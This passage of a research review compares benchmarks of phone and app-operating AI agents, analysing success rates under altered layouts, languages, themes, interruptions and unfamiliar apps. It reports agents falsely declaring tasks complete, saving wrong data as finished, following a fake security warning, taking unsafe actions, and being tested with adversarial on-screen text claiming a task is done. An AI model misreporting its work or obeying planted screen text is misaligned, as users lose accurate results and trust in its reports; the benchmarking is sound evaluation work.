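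All nine agents saw only screenshots. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each worked with UI-Venus-72B, an open model that specialises in operating screens. The commercial model planned the steps, and UI-Venus-72B found the right place on the screen to carry them out, a job known as grounding. These are the success rates for those two pairs, for UI-Venus-72B on its own and for MAI-UI-8B, the open model that did best in this test:

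| Agent | Original | Chinese instructions | Reworded instructions | Dark theme | Landscape tablet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 35% | 35% | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 40% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 25% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| UI-Venus-72B alone | 15% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Average of all nine agents | 19% | 19% | 20% | 19% | 11% |

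Each task is worth five points, and every agent's rate is a multiple of five, which is consistent with each agent trying each task once. Gemini's five-point loss on the tablet is therefore a single task, and a second attempt could easily have had a different result.

Rewording the instructions doesn't change what is being asked, so the results give a rough idea of how much scores move for no important reason. Eight of the nine agents gained or lost at most one task when the wording changed, and Gemini lost two. By that standard, the tablet is the only setting that clearly affected the group. Together, the nine agents succeeded 35 times out of 180 in the original setting, 34 to 36 times in each of the other phone settings, and 20 times on the tablet. Seven agents did worse on the tablet than in the original setting, and none did better.

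These nine agents provide less evidence than nine unrelated ones would, because three use UI-Venus-72B and two use another open model, GUI-Owl-7B. All nine also attempted the same 20 tasks, so a few tasks that are awkward on a tablet could account for much of the loss.

Of the two strongest agents in *VenusBench-Mobile*, Gemini lost more from the reworded instructions than from the tablet, and GPT-5.1 lost more from the Chinese instructions than from the tablet. These figures don't fit the paper's description of the tablet as causing the largest drops across all models. The paper also says that even the strongest agents have near-zero success under these variations, but it means the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five settings, which is a much stricter measure than the success rate in any one of them.

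The two commercial models used the same grounder, so comparing them helps show where failures come from. With Chinese instructions, GPT-5.1 fell from eight completed tasks to three, the largest fall in the test, while Gemini stayed at seven. On the tablet, GPT-5.1 completed four tasks and Gemini six, but UI-Venus-72B completed only one on its own. The grounder could evidently find many of the right buttons on a tablet when another model specified the target. Handling a new layout therefore seems to depend on planning as well as accurate tapping.

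The tablet variant changes the device and the orientation together. On a wide screen, an app may show a list and its details side by side, where a phone would show them on separate pages. A rotated phone instead leaves very little height for the page, so the tablet results are poor evidence of how agents handle rotated phones.

Most of the open models also scored low in the original setting, so their scores could not fall far. GUI-Owl-7B completed three tasks in the original setting and none on the tablet. Its generalisation gap was only 15 points, the largest possible from that starting score.

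### One alteration for each AndroidWorld task

AndroidReality has a larger sample of 116 tasks, each with one fixed alteration. Liu and colleagues ran each altered task once per agent. The table shows results for six agents from the GUI-Owl family of open models. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| Agent | Unaltered phone | Altered phone | Gap in points |
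|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.8% | 48.3% | 15.5 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 48.7% | 26.3% | 22.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 43.1% | 29.7% | 13.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.9% | 37.1% | 19.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 67.7% | 43.1% | 24.6 |

The table omits two agents from the UI-TARS family because their scores on the unaltered phone come from an earlier paper. The gaps for the other six agents amount to roughly 15 to 29 tasks each. Chance alone is unlikely to produce losses that large in all six, even though each pairing was run only once.

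Larger and newer models did not lose fewer points when the phone was altered. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B had the highest score on ordinary AndroidWorld, where the phone is unaltered, but lost the most points on the altered phone. The older and smaller GUI-Owl-7B scored four points lower than it on the unaltered phone but five points higher on the altered one.

These totals combine display changes, interruptions and faults in carrying out actions. The published percentages imply that 44 tasks had a display change, 44 had an interruption and 28 had an action fault. Two of the agents show how differently the losses could fall:

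| Agent | Display changes | Interruptions | Action faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 54.5% to 29.5% | 31.8% to 29.5% | 42.9% to 30.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 56.8% to 43.2% | 61.4% to 35.2% | 50.0% to 30.4% |

Display changes lowered the 4B agent's score the most, but they lowered the 8B agent's score the least, by 14 points compared with 26 for interruptions. Liu and colleagues conclude that display changes lower scores the most and action faults the least, which doesn't fit the 8B agent's results.

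The different mix of tasks in each group also affects the comparison. On the unaltered phone, the 4B agent completed 24 of the 44 tasks in the display group but only 14 of the 44 in the interruption group, so it had fewer successes to lose to interruptions.

Display changes also made agents slower. The 8B agent took about seven more steps per task when the display changed and about two more when something interrupted it. The 4B agent took four more steps when the display changed, while interruptions barely affected its step count. Many of the extra steps may have been repeated taps on the wrong spot.

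### Tapping where the button used to be

Liu and colleagues reviewed the failed attempts by hand. After a layout change, agents often gave coordinates for the usual layout, so the tap landed on empty space or a neighbouring control. When the screen didn't change as expected, the agent tapped the same spot again, in extreme cases dozens of times.

In one task, GUI-Owl-7B had to move an "X" to the bottom-right corner of a grid with on-screen arrow buttons. It correctly chose the "Right" button but failed to locate it, and kept tapping the same wrong place until it ran out of steps.

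The paper's explanation is that agents have learned to associate certain areas of the screen with certain functions and don't re-examine the screen when a tap fails. Liu and colleagues also ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which may have contributed because it makes a model choose its most probable output nearly every time. When a tap has no effect, the next screenshot looks the same and only the action history is different, so the model is likely to give the same answer again.

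The worst display change was a slightly more compact screen. It reduced display density to 85% of its usual value and resolution to 94%, which together should make text and buttons about 10% smaller relative to the screen. The average success rate of the six GUI-Owl agents fell from 59.4% to 12.5%. Based on the percentages, this change appears to have covered eight tasks, with four agents completing one each, one agent completing two, and GUI-Owl-1.5-32B completing none.

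The six agents may have collapsed so similarly because they share a weakness, or because of a technical fault. If the software that turns coordinates into touches kept using the old resolution, even accurate taps would land in the wrong place. The success rates are consistent with both explanations. Liu and colleagues also counted skipped runs and runs with no result as failures when they broke down GUI-Owl-1.5-32B's results by alteration, so the agent may not have caused all the losses there.

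A test without live agents suggests that changes like these need not make a task much harder. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) reports a test of fixed programs that operated a phone without consulting a language model. The changes included text at 1.3 and 0.85 times the usual size, display density at 0.85 times the usual level, a French interface and a dark theme. Among programs that had worked on the unaltered phone, the average failure rate was zero in two of the three groups tested and 10% in the third. The programs may have found controls by their internal identifiers rather than their positions. Average failure rates were much higher, between 83% and 100%, when interruptions such as permission requests appeared.

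Landscape orientation was among the most harmful display changes for both GUI-Owl-1.5-32B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. Switching from the ordinary theme to the dark one sharply lowered the 32B agent's success rate but raised the 8B agent's. Both agents attempted the same few tasks, so this difference may be mostly luck.

Liu and colleagues do not name large text among the most harmful display changes for either of these agents. This is mildly encouraging, but a handful of tasks is too few to show that large text is harmless.

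Small text caused a failure that is harder to spot than an agent tapping the same place 30 times. GUI-Owl-7B had to create a contact, and the smaller text had shifted the form's fields. The agent typed the phone number into the "Company" field and saved the contact without correcting the mistake, leaving the user with a wrong entry that looked finished.

The other common failures came from action faults and interruptions. Some agents didn't notice when the phone dropped a tap, and carried on as though it had worked. Others treated an interruption as part of the task. GUI-Owl-7B was supposed to delete three recipes, but it followed a fake security warning through several pages of checks and never reached the recipe app. In another attempt, on a task to set the screen brightness, it correctly dismissed a notification, landed back on the home screen, and declared the task complete without changing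 the brightness.

### GPT-5.5 in altered apps

Wu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, in two existing agent designs, Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent. Their benchmark, RealGUINoise, has 35 phone tasks in five open-source apps that cover weather, nearby places, videos, shopping and public transport. Each agent tried every task three times in the original app and three times in an altered version, with at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as completed if any of the three attempts succeeded.

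With no success detector, GPT-5.5 itself judged the attempts from the recorded screens and actions, using written criteria for each task. In a pilot study that also covered web tasks, its verdicts on task completion agreed with people's 94% of the time. An error rate of a few per cent matters in a test of 35 tasks, but it is too small to explain the main result.

Each agent completed 14 of the 35 tasks (40%) in the original apps. In the altered apps, Mobile-Agent-E completed nine (25.7%) and AppAgent three (8.6%). The agents used the same model and had the same score in the original apps, so the gap in the altered apps must come largely from other parts of their design. The scores are also generous, because an agent that succeeds once in three attempts gets the same credit as one that succeeds every time.

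Of the seven alterations, one makes text and controls smaller and another turns the app from portrait to landscape. Wu and colleagues group these two with a dark overlay and a full-screen promotion as "visual" changes. Under this group of four, Mobile-Agent-E's successes fell by 12.5% and AppAgent's by 62.5%.

Those percentages fit Mobile-Agent-E losing one task out of eight and AppAgent losing five out of eight. By subtraction, Mobile-Agent-E would have lost four of its six other successes, and AppAgent all six, to the incoming call, the notification and an alteration involving the keyboard. Interruptions therefore appear to have been the bigger problem for both. The visual result combines rotation, small text and two other changes, and their effects can't be separated. If the 35 tasks were spread evenly, each alteration covered only five.

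AppAgent's poor result is surprising because it chooses from labelled elements in Android's screen description, so the software should still find a button that has moved. Mobile-Agent-E coped much better, although it gives coordinates, with help from tools that locate text and icons in the screenshot. It also has separate stages for planning and for checking what an action did, which may have helped it to recover. Wu and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory because the agents differ in several ways.

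The alterations also led to unsafe behaviour, which the judge assessed mainly against a list of unsafe actions and consequences for each task. The share of attempts without an unsafe action fell from 100% for both agents in the original apps to 80% for Mobile-Agent-E and 54% for AppAgent in the altered ones. These figures combine all seven alterations, so they don't show whether rotation or small text alone led to unsafe actions.

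### Whether stronger models recover better

Two other studies tested recent models without changing the layout. They help show whether poor recovery is limited to small open models. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults such as pop-ups, hidden parts of the screen and misdirected taps into 236 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed, based on its best of three attempts.

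| | Without faults | Average with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 56.6% |
| People | 94.1% | 93.4% |

The result for people shows that the faults they faced left nearly all the tasks possible. The models lost eight or nine points, less than the GUI-Owl agents lost in AndroidReality. However, best-of-three scoring gives a model two more chances to avoid or overcome a fault, while AndroidReality allows only one attempt.

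*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) followed eleven models step by step on real phones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest score for recovering from a mistake. Across all the models, 51% of successful attempts included a detour or a loop. Newer models evidently go wrong in this way too, and an ordinary success rate does not show this when they eventually reach the goal.

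### How the results compare with those from 2024

The newer studies support B-MoCA's broad finding that an agent's success rate on one phone can be a poor predictor of its success rate on another. They also confirm that agents with similar scores on a standard phone can react very differently to a change. This happened with Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in B-MoCA, and with Mobile-Agent-E and AppAgent in RealGUINoise.

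B-MoCA and AndroidReality give different results for display size. In B-MoCA, GPT-4o had less trouble with a smaller display density than with a larger one, but in AndroidReality a modest reduction severely hurt the performance of almost every GUI-Owl agent. Unless a technical fault caused the difference, the most likely reason is that GPT-4o tapped elements by number, whereas the GUI-Owl agents had to supply coordinates.

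The language results are hard to compare because nobody repeated B-MoCA's test of a translated interface. *VenusBench-Mobile* translated the instructions, and AndroidReality's locale change affects only the format of dates and times. Neither benchmark rearranged the home screen, although missing icons harmed GPT-4o the most, so it is unclear from these studies whether a newer agent would search for a missing app or tap the wrong one, as GPT-4o sometimes did.

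The sizes of the gaps also cannot show whether agents have become better at handling unfamiliar phones, because the tasks, the changes and the agents' inputs all differed between the studies. Running current agents on B-MoCA's original environments would test this more directly.

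## Do an app's theme, text and stored data change the result?

People who own the same phone can see different things in the same app. One user has a dark theme, another has German text, and each has their own messages and playlists. Two studies vary these features without changing how the apps work. Both use simulated apps that run in a web browser.

### Six simple apps in eight versions

*OpenApps*, which Meta released in November 2025, contains a messenger, a calendar, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. It doesn't use a phone, so its results don't measure the effects of home screens, rotation or Android's own settings. D'Oro and colleagues rate the apps as only partly realistic and note that no automatic check confirms that every version of a task is possible.

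Purpose-built apps let testers control what changes. Here, a configuration file sets the colours, fonts, text and stored entries, so a tester can switch to a dark theme, leave everything else alone and attribute any clear drop in performance to the theme.

The test has 15 short tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list or deleting a calendar event. Besides the standard version, three versions change the apps' appearance and four change their content. The "adversarial" version contains text meant to derail the agent, such as a banner stating that the task is complete. Seven agents attempted the tasks, with three random seeds per task and more than 10,000 attempts in all. These are the average success rates of six of them over all 15 tasks:

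| Agent | Standard | Dark theme | Black and white | Difficult font | German | Long text | Misleading text | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 82% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% | 77% | 76% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% | 42% | 43% | 42% | 19% | 23% | 23% |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 12% | 29% | 23% | 2% | 12% | 7% | 2% |
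| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 14% | 23% | 10% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The two strongest agents, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were fairly steady. GPT-4o scored lowest in the standard version, and Claude Sonnet 4 never fell more than six points below its standard score. UI-TARS and Kimi-VL each lost most of their successes in at least one version. The dark theme lowered UI-TARS's score the most, while German and adversarial text lowered Kimi-VL's the most.

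The strongest agents may have stayed steady partly because the tasks were easy for them. On ten longer tasks that combined several apps, GPT-4o got at least one step right in 67% of attempts, about three times as often as it finished the whole task. These tasks used only the standard version, so they do not show whether GPT-4o would stay as steady on harder tasks.

Agents built on newer models can still complete fewer tasks when an interface changes. In RealGUINoise, Wu and colleagues also tested five web agents, four built on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. All five completed fewer tasks on altered pages, and the least affected lost 13.8% of its successes. The changes included delays and misleading controls as well as visual changes, so the result is only loosely comparable with the effect of changing a theme.

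### Why the headline ranges look so large

The best-known result from *OpenApps* is that Kimi-VL's average success rate ranged from 63% to 4% across versions. In the table above, it ranges from 29% to 2%, because *OpenApps* leaves tasks that an agent never solved out of its better-known averages. The 63% and 4% figures fit an average over seven tasks instead of 15, which roughly doubles every score and widens the range from 27 points to 59.

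It makes sense to leave those tasks out, because a task that an agent always fails cannot show whether a dark theme makes it harder. But the average then covers only tasks the agent completes at least sometimes. Those tasks differ between agents, so Kimi-VL's 63% is not comparable with another agent's average.

The ranges for single tasks also need care, because they run from the best version to the worst, whereas a generalisation gap starts from the reference version. On the task of forwarding a message, such as passing Bob's latest message to Charlie, the reported success rates range from 42% to 0% for GPT-4o and from 75% to 20% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o's 42% came with the difficult font. In the standard version, which is the reference, it succeeded only 7% of the time, so its largest gap was seven points.

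Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 22% of the time in the standard version, barely more often than with the dark theme, where it did worst. The full results also include a 100% success rate with long text, so the reported range understates the spread. There is no obvious reason why a difficult font or longer text would make a message easier to forward, and chance probably explains part of these swings.

The evidence that versions matter is stronger when all the tasks are combined. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation of results across versions was more than twice that across repeated attempts in one version.

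### Why the dark theme hurt UI-TARS

UI-TARS fell from 41% to 5% in the dark theme, while no other agent in the table lost more than nine points. It was the only one of the six that worked from screenshots alone. The other five also received the accessibility tree, where a button's label is the same whatever its colour. The developers suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast made the screen harder for UI-TARS to read.

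Another of their experiments shows that contrast can't be the whole explanation. They ran UI-TARS at three screen resolutions:

| Screen resolution | Standard | Dark theme | Black and white | Difficult font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 69% | 6% | 64% | 76% |
| 1,280 × 720 | 63% | 61% | 52% | 70% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% | 42% | 42% |

These scores are higher than those in the earlier table, perhaps because they leave out tasks that UI-TARS never solved. The dark theme lowered the agent's score by 63 points at the highest resolution, but by only one or two points at the two lower resolutions. The colours were presumably the same at every resolution, so low contrast alone should have caused trouble at all three. The failure seems to depend on the combination of a dark theme and a large image, but the experiment does not show why.

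A test that varied one factor at a time would miss this kind of interaction. A developer who tuned UI-TARS on the standard theme would choose the highest resolution, because it scores six points higher than the middle one on that theme. For users with a dark theme, that choice would lower the success rate by 55 points.

A smaller experiment compared popular fonts on three tasks of adding items to the to-do list. UI-TARS succeeded every time with Inter and Open Sans but only 33% of the time with Roboto, Android's standard typeface. This could be a fluke because there were only three tasks, but it is a reason to test common fonts as well as deliberately difficult ones.

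### Why German had opposite effects

The task instructions stayed in English when the apps switched to German, so an agent had to match them to German labels. Kimi-VL was bad at this. Its success rate at opening a named page fell from 93% to zero. On the other tasks, it went to an irrelevant page in half of its attempts, compared with a quarter in the standard version. This one weakness could cause failures in many tasks, much as a missing icon did in B-MoCA.

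Kimi-VL probably scored lower in German because its German is weak, although the developers did not test its language ability separately. GPT-4o scored almost the same in German as in English, which is consistent with its good results in French and Korean in B-MoCA. UI-TARS's scores also changed little, perhaps because it could recognise buttons by their icons and positions.

Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose from 75% to 82% in German. About half of the gain came from the task of forwarding a message, where it rose from 22% to 75%. The developers don't explain why German would make this task easier, so the evidence that German helped Claude is weaker than the evidence that it hurt Kimi-VL, which lost nearly all its successes.

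### Loops, wrong pages and invalid actions

The developers also counted loops, in which an agent repeated the same action or sequence of actions. Failed attempts averaged 1.5 loops and successful ones 0.2. For UI-TARS, the average rose from 1.2 in the standard version to 2.2 in the dark theme.

Some of that increase in looping comes from the higher number of failures. If UI-TARS had looped at the average rates for failed and successful attempts, its extra failures would have raised the count by about half. The actual count nearly doubled, so the agent probably also looped in a larger share of its failed attempts. It went to an irrelevant page in 50% of attempts in the dark theme, up from 5%, which suggests that it often misread the screen from the start.

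An invalid action is one that the software cannot carry out, such as a click on an element that does not exist. GPT-4o made none in the standard version and an average of 0.07 per attempt with adversarial text. Qwen2.5-VL's average rose from 0.01 to 0.20 with long text.

UI-TARS took far more invalid actions than the others, but the number fell from 2.1 per attempt to 0.7 in the dark theme, where it did worst. Its most common invalid actions included "finished" and "wait", sensible commands that the test software did not accept. The lower count may mean that UI-TARS signalled less often that it had completed the task.

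Misleading text raised Qwen2.5-VL's success rate from 8% to 23%, and its success at opening a named page from 6% to 100%. But the model also went to irrelevant pages in 36% of attempts, up from 3%. These results are easy to misread, since the model may have gone to few irrelevant pages in the standard version because it rarely managed to open a page at all.

### The same app for ten different users

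An app's stored data can also reflect its user's interests and history. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) tests whether agents serve different users of the same app equally well.

The first analysis used recorded screens from 83 real users. About 86% of the screen segments (stretches of consecutive actions on one screen) contained text that only one user of that app had. Six agents scored an average of five points lower on those segments. But the recordings also involved different tasks, so the personal text may not have caused the difference.

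For a controlled test, Park and colleagues created app data for ten fictional users with different interests. A program picked the songs, posts, videos and other items that best matched each user and put them into the apps, usually in lists of 20. The buttons and menus stayed the same. The ten apps imitate services such as Spotify, Reddit and WeChat and run in a browser-based simulation of Android that Wu, Hao and colleagues introduced in *MobileGym* (2026).

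Each of the 30 task templates, such as opening a post or playing a recently played song, has four forms. The target is either an item that all ten users have or one from the user's own content, and the instruction either names the target or describes it indirectly. That makes 120 tasks per user and 1,200 in total. Six open models attempted each task once, using only screenshots.

Park and colleagues report both the ordinary success rate and the share of the 120 tasks that an agent completed for all ten users. They also divide tasks into steps and compare steps on screens with personal content to those on screens that look the same for everyone.

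| Agent | Success rate | Completed for all ten users | Steps achieved on shared screens | Steps achieved on personal screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 53.7% | 21.7% | 85.3% | 69.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53.4% | 25.8% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 49.5% | 16.7% | 77.4% | 69.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 48.5% | 22.5% | 79.7% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 47.6% | 19.2% | 79.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5% | 22.5% | 74.6% | 67.6% |

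The agents succeeded in about half of their attempts, but completed only 17% to 26% of the tasks for all ten users. Those tasks accounted for about half of MAI-UI's successes and about a third of GUI-Owl's. AutoGLM had the highest success rate, but it completed slightly fewer tasks for all ten users than UI-TARS did.

No user fared far worse than the others overall. Averaged over the six agents, the success rate ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users. The range was about seven points when every user had the same target and about 14 points when the target came from the user's own content. The seven-point range is the fairer comparison, because personal targets differ and some may be harder to find.

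All six agents completed a smaller share of steps on personal screens than on shared ones, with an average gap of 12 percentage points. Personal content may not be the only reason. Steps on shared screens often involve tapping a fixed tab or menu, while steps on personal screens often involve finding one item in a long list, which could be harder even if every user had the same list.

Many of the failures on personal screens came from choosing the wrong item, especially when the right one was not yet in view. In one attempt on the imitation Reddit, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling further. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in B-MoCA when an app was missing from the home screen. The software also shuffles the lists, so an item near the top for one user may require scrolling for another. Some of the differences between users may therefore come from an item's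 position rather than the content around it.

The wording of the instruction had a larger effect than the choice of user. Agents succeeded 59.3% of the time when the instruction named the target and 40.7% when it described the target indirectly. A language model wrote the instructions, and the test includes some with problems that an automatic review flagged but did not resolve. Some descriptions may therefore have fitted more than one item, so an agent could fail despite making a reasonable choice.

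## Does success in one app carry over to another?

Two people who want to save the same phone number may use different contacts apps, with different buttons and menus. AnyAppBench, which Tran and colleagues released in September 2026, measures how much an agent's success rate changes when only the app is different.

Other tests measure transfer between apps less directly. *TransBench* covers transfer between app versions, platforms and apps, but Tran and colleagues note that its cross-app part mainly tests whether a model can find controls on static screens, not whether it can finish a task on a live phone. The agent in *UIAnchor* (2026) completed 61.1% of 37 new tasks in nine unseen apps, compared with 54.7% for GUI-Owl-7B. This is evidence that agents can work in unfamiliar apps, but calculating a generalisation gap would also require a score for the same tasks in familiar apps.

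### A hundred tasks in 52 apps

AnyAppBench covers ten categories of app: to-do lists, notes, finance, music, calendars, text messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks. Each category has ten task templates, and an agent attempts all ten in every app in the category. There are 52 apps, 11 from AndroidWorld and 41 new, which gives 520 pairs of template and app. Of the 100 templates, 48 keep the intent of AndroidWorld tasks and 52 are new.

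Two pairs count as the same task if they require the same outcome, such as the 6:00 pm alarm, which can be set in any clock app. Every pair has its own success detector. The detectors check stored data for 56 templates, read the screen for 28, and use both or switch between them for 16. Some clock apps, for instance, store an alarm where a detector can find it, while others only show it on the screen.

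The benchmark also includes a task-app pair only if a person could finish the task in that app. This excludes impossible tasks, but not harder ones. Apps that do the same job can differ in their permissions, vocabulary and number of steps. A lower score in the new apps may therefore mean that they are unfamiliar, harder to use, or both.

Each of the thirteen agents attempted every pair three times, making 1,560 attempts per agent. Five are open models trained to operate screens. Lin, Liu and colleagues trained one of these, UI-Voyager-4B, on more than 7,000 tasks generated from AndroidWorld (*UI-Voyager*, 2026). Three are general-purpose open models, and one, Mobile-Agent-v3, is an agent framework. The other four use Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.1, alone or with UI-Venus-Ground-72B, a specialist model that finds the controls on screen.

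### How much agents lost in the new apps

Across all 13 agents, the average success rate fell by about 12 points, from 43.6% in the original apps to 31.4% in the new ones. The average for 11 of the agents fell from 38.7% to 27.3%, which implies that the average for the other two fell from about 71% to 54%. These two stronger agents therefore lost more points on average than the rest.

These are the results for each agent, shown separately for the templates inherited from AndroidWorld and the new ones. Every app counts equally in the averages.

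| Agent | Inherited templates, original apps | Inherited templates, new apps | New templates, original apps | New templates, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with grounder | 73.8% | 61.0% | 82.0% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 with grounder | 66.2% | 50.6% | 70.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| UI-Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
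| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 48.9% | 34.5% | 34.2% | 27.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5% | 28.8% | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.4% | 25.3% | 40.0% | 27.4% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 33.7% | 24.7% | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 31.6% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 25.1% | 22.5% | 32.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 21.7% | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| Average | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

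All 13 agents did worse in the new apps, on both sets of templates. On the inherited templates, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell the most, by 29 points, and UI-Venus-7B's fell the least, by less than three. But UI-Venus-7B succeeded only a quarter of the time in the original apps, and Gemini still completed more than twice as many tasks as UI-Venus-7B in the new ones.

Changing the app also changed how the open models compared. UI-Voyager-4B led MAI-UI-8B by 11 points on the inherited templates in the original apps, but the two were level in the new apps. A developer who chose UI-Voyager-4B because of its results in AndroidWorld's apps would expect an advantage that users of other apps wouldn't see.

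The success rates in the original apps are also well below the same models' published scores on AndroidWorld. Lin and colleagues' comparison lists AndroidWorld scores of 70.7% for MAI-UI-8B and 66.4% for GUI-Owl-7B, while the two models score 42.5% and 31.6% in AnyAppBench's original apps. The inherited templates keep the intent of AndroidWorld's tasks but not always the exact tasks, and the mix of apps is different. AnyAppBench therefore measures the gap from its own reference score, not from the AndroidWorld score that developers usually advertise.

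### What the new templates rule out

Several of the agents had been trained or tuned on AndroidWorld and might have learned its particular tasks. That would inflate their scores in the original apps and make the gap look like a failure to generalise between apps.

If practice on AndroidWorld's tasks caused most of the gap, the gap should be smaller on the new templates, which AndroidWorld doesn't contain. It was 13.3 points on the inherited templates and 13.8 on the new ones, so familiarity with the tasks is unlikely to be the main cause.

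Familiarity with the apps may still raise the reference score. The new templates used for that score still rely on AndroidWorld's apps, so an agent that had learned to use Google Contacts would have an advantage there even on a task it had never seen. No one outside the companies knows which of the 52 apps were in the commercial models' training data.

UI-Voyager-4B seems to be an exception. It lost 25 points on the inherited templates but only four on the new ones, as one might expect from its training on thousands of variations of AndroidWorld's tasks. However, the app-by-app results in the same paper don't show this pattern. On the new templates, with each app weighted equally, UI-Voyager-4B averaged about 30% in the original apps and 11% in the new ones, a gap of 19 points.

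The same calculation for all 13 agents gives average scores that fall from 55% to 40% in the new apps on the inherited templates, and from 37% to 24% on the new templates. These averages differ from the figures in the main table by as much as nine points, and the two sets of templates no longer have similar starting scores. The drops are still similar, at about 15 and 12 points. The finding that agents do worse in the new apps on both kinds of template is therefore much more reliable than any single agent's figures.

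Those figures can change considerably depending on which single app is counted as an original, because there are only 11 originals. One of the paper's tables names Google Clock as the original clock app, and another names a different one. In the app-by-app results, UI-Venus-7B's gap on the inherited templates is 11 points with Google Clock as the original and three points with the other app.

### Some apps are much harder than others

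The averages also hide large differences between the new apps. These are the success rates of five agents on the eight new contacts templates, such as editing a contact or adding one to the favourites, with 24 attempts per app:

| Agent | Google Contacts (original) | Fossify Contacts | Simple Contacts Pro SE | Right Contact | Connect You |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92% | 88% | 96% | 71% |
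| GPT-5.1 | 88% | 79% | 79% | 67% | 38% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 79% | 29% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 67% | 4% | 71% | 8% | 0% |
| UI-Voyager-4B | 63% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

For Gemini, three of the four new apps were nearly as easy as Google Contacts. MAI-UI-8B completed most tasks in Google Contacts but none in Right Contact or Connect You. Its average across the new apps would therefore be a poor guide to how well it works in either of those two.

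GPT-5.1 completed a task in one contacts app but not in another. The task was to create a contact for "Jack White" and mark it as a favourite. In Google Contacts, it filled in the form, saved the contact and starred it. In Right Contact, it entered the name and number but never finished saving the contact or marking it as a favourite.

Other categories had smaller gaps, or none. On the inherited text-message templates, the agents averaged 81% in the original app and between 65% and 76% in the three new ones. On the new map templates, they scored 43% and 41% in the two new apps, compared with 35% in AndroidWorld's map app. An unfamiliar app can evidently be easier than the original if its design is simpler or suits the agent better.

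Two results look more like technical faults than failures to generalise. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 each failed all 30 attempts in the clock app Chrono, although the much weaker Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded there more than half the time and Gemini succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts when it used the grounder. In the music app SicMu Neo, all 13 agents scored exactly 20% on the five inherited templates. They would get this score if one template always passed and the other four always failed, which suggests something other than the agents' ability decided the result.

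Neither oddity could explain the overall gap of 20 to 29 points. Even a perfect score in Chrono would raise Gemini's average across the 41 new apps by little more than two points.

### Does a written plan help?

An agent might fail in a new app because it doesn't know what steps the task requires, or because it can't find and operate the controls for those steps. Tran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving agents a plan.

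Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a short list of sub-goals from the instruction alone, without seeing the app. For adding a contact, the sub-goals might be to open a new contact form, enter the details and save them. The list for a given task was the same in every app. Five open models with four to eight billion parameters then attempted the tasks twice with the list and twice without it, which produced 5,165 matched pairs of attempts.

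| | Messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks | To-do lists, notes, finance, music and calendars |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without a plan | 37.8% | 18.3% |
| Success rate with a plan | 40.9% | 14.8% |
| Overall change in points | +3.2 | −3.5 |
| Change in the original apps | +6.2 | −6.3 |
| Change in the new apps | +2.3 | −2.8 |
| Failures that became successes | 265 | 137 |
| Successes that became failures | 193 | 238 |

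The gains in one half of the benchmark almost offset the losses in the other. Overall, the plans turned 402 failures into successes and 431 successes into failures, a net loss of about half a point.

Much of the change came from two models. In the categories where plans helped, UI-Venus-7B gained 9.6 points, while the other four models gained between 0.7 and 2.4, which chance could explain. In the categories where plans hurt, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 10.7 points, and none of the other losses was clearly more than chance. The gain was also less consistent than the loss. In the second run alone, it was only 2.1 points, which chance could also explain.

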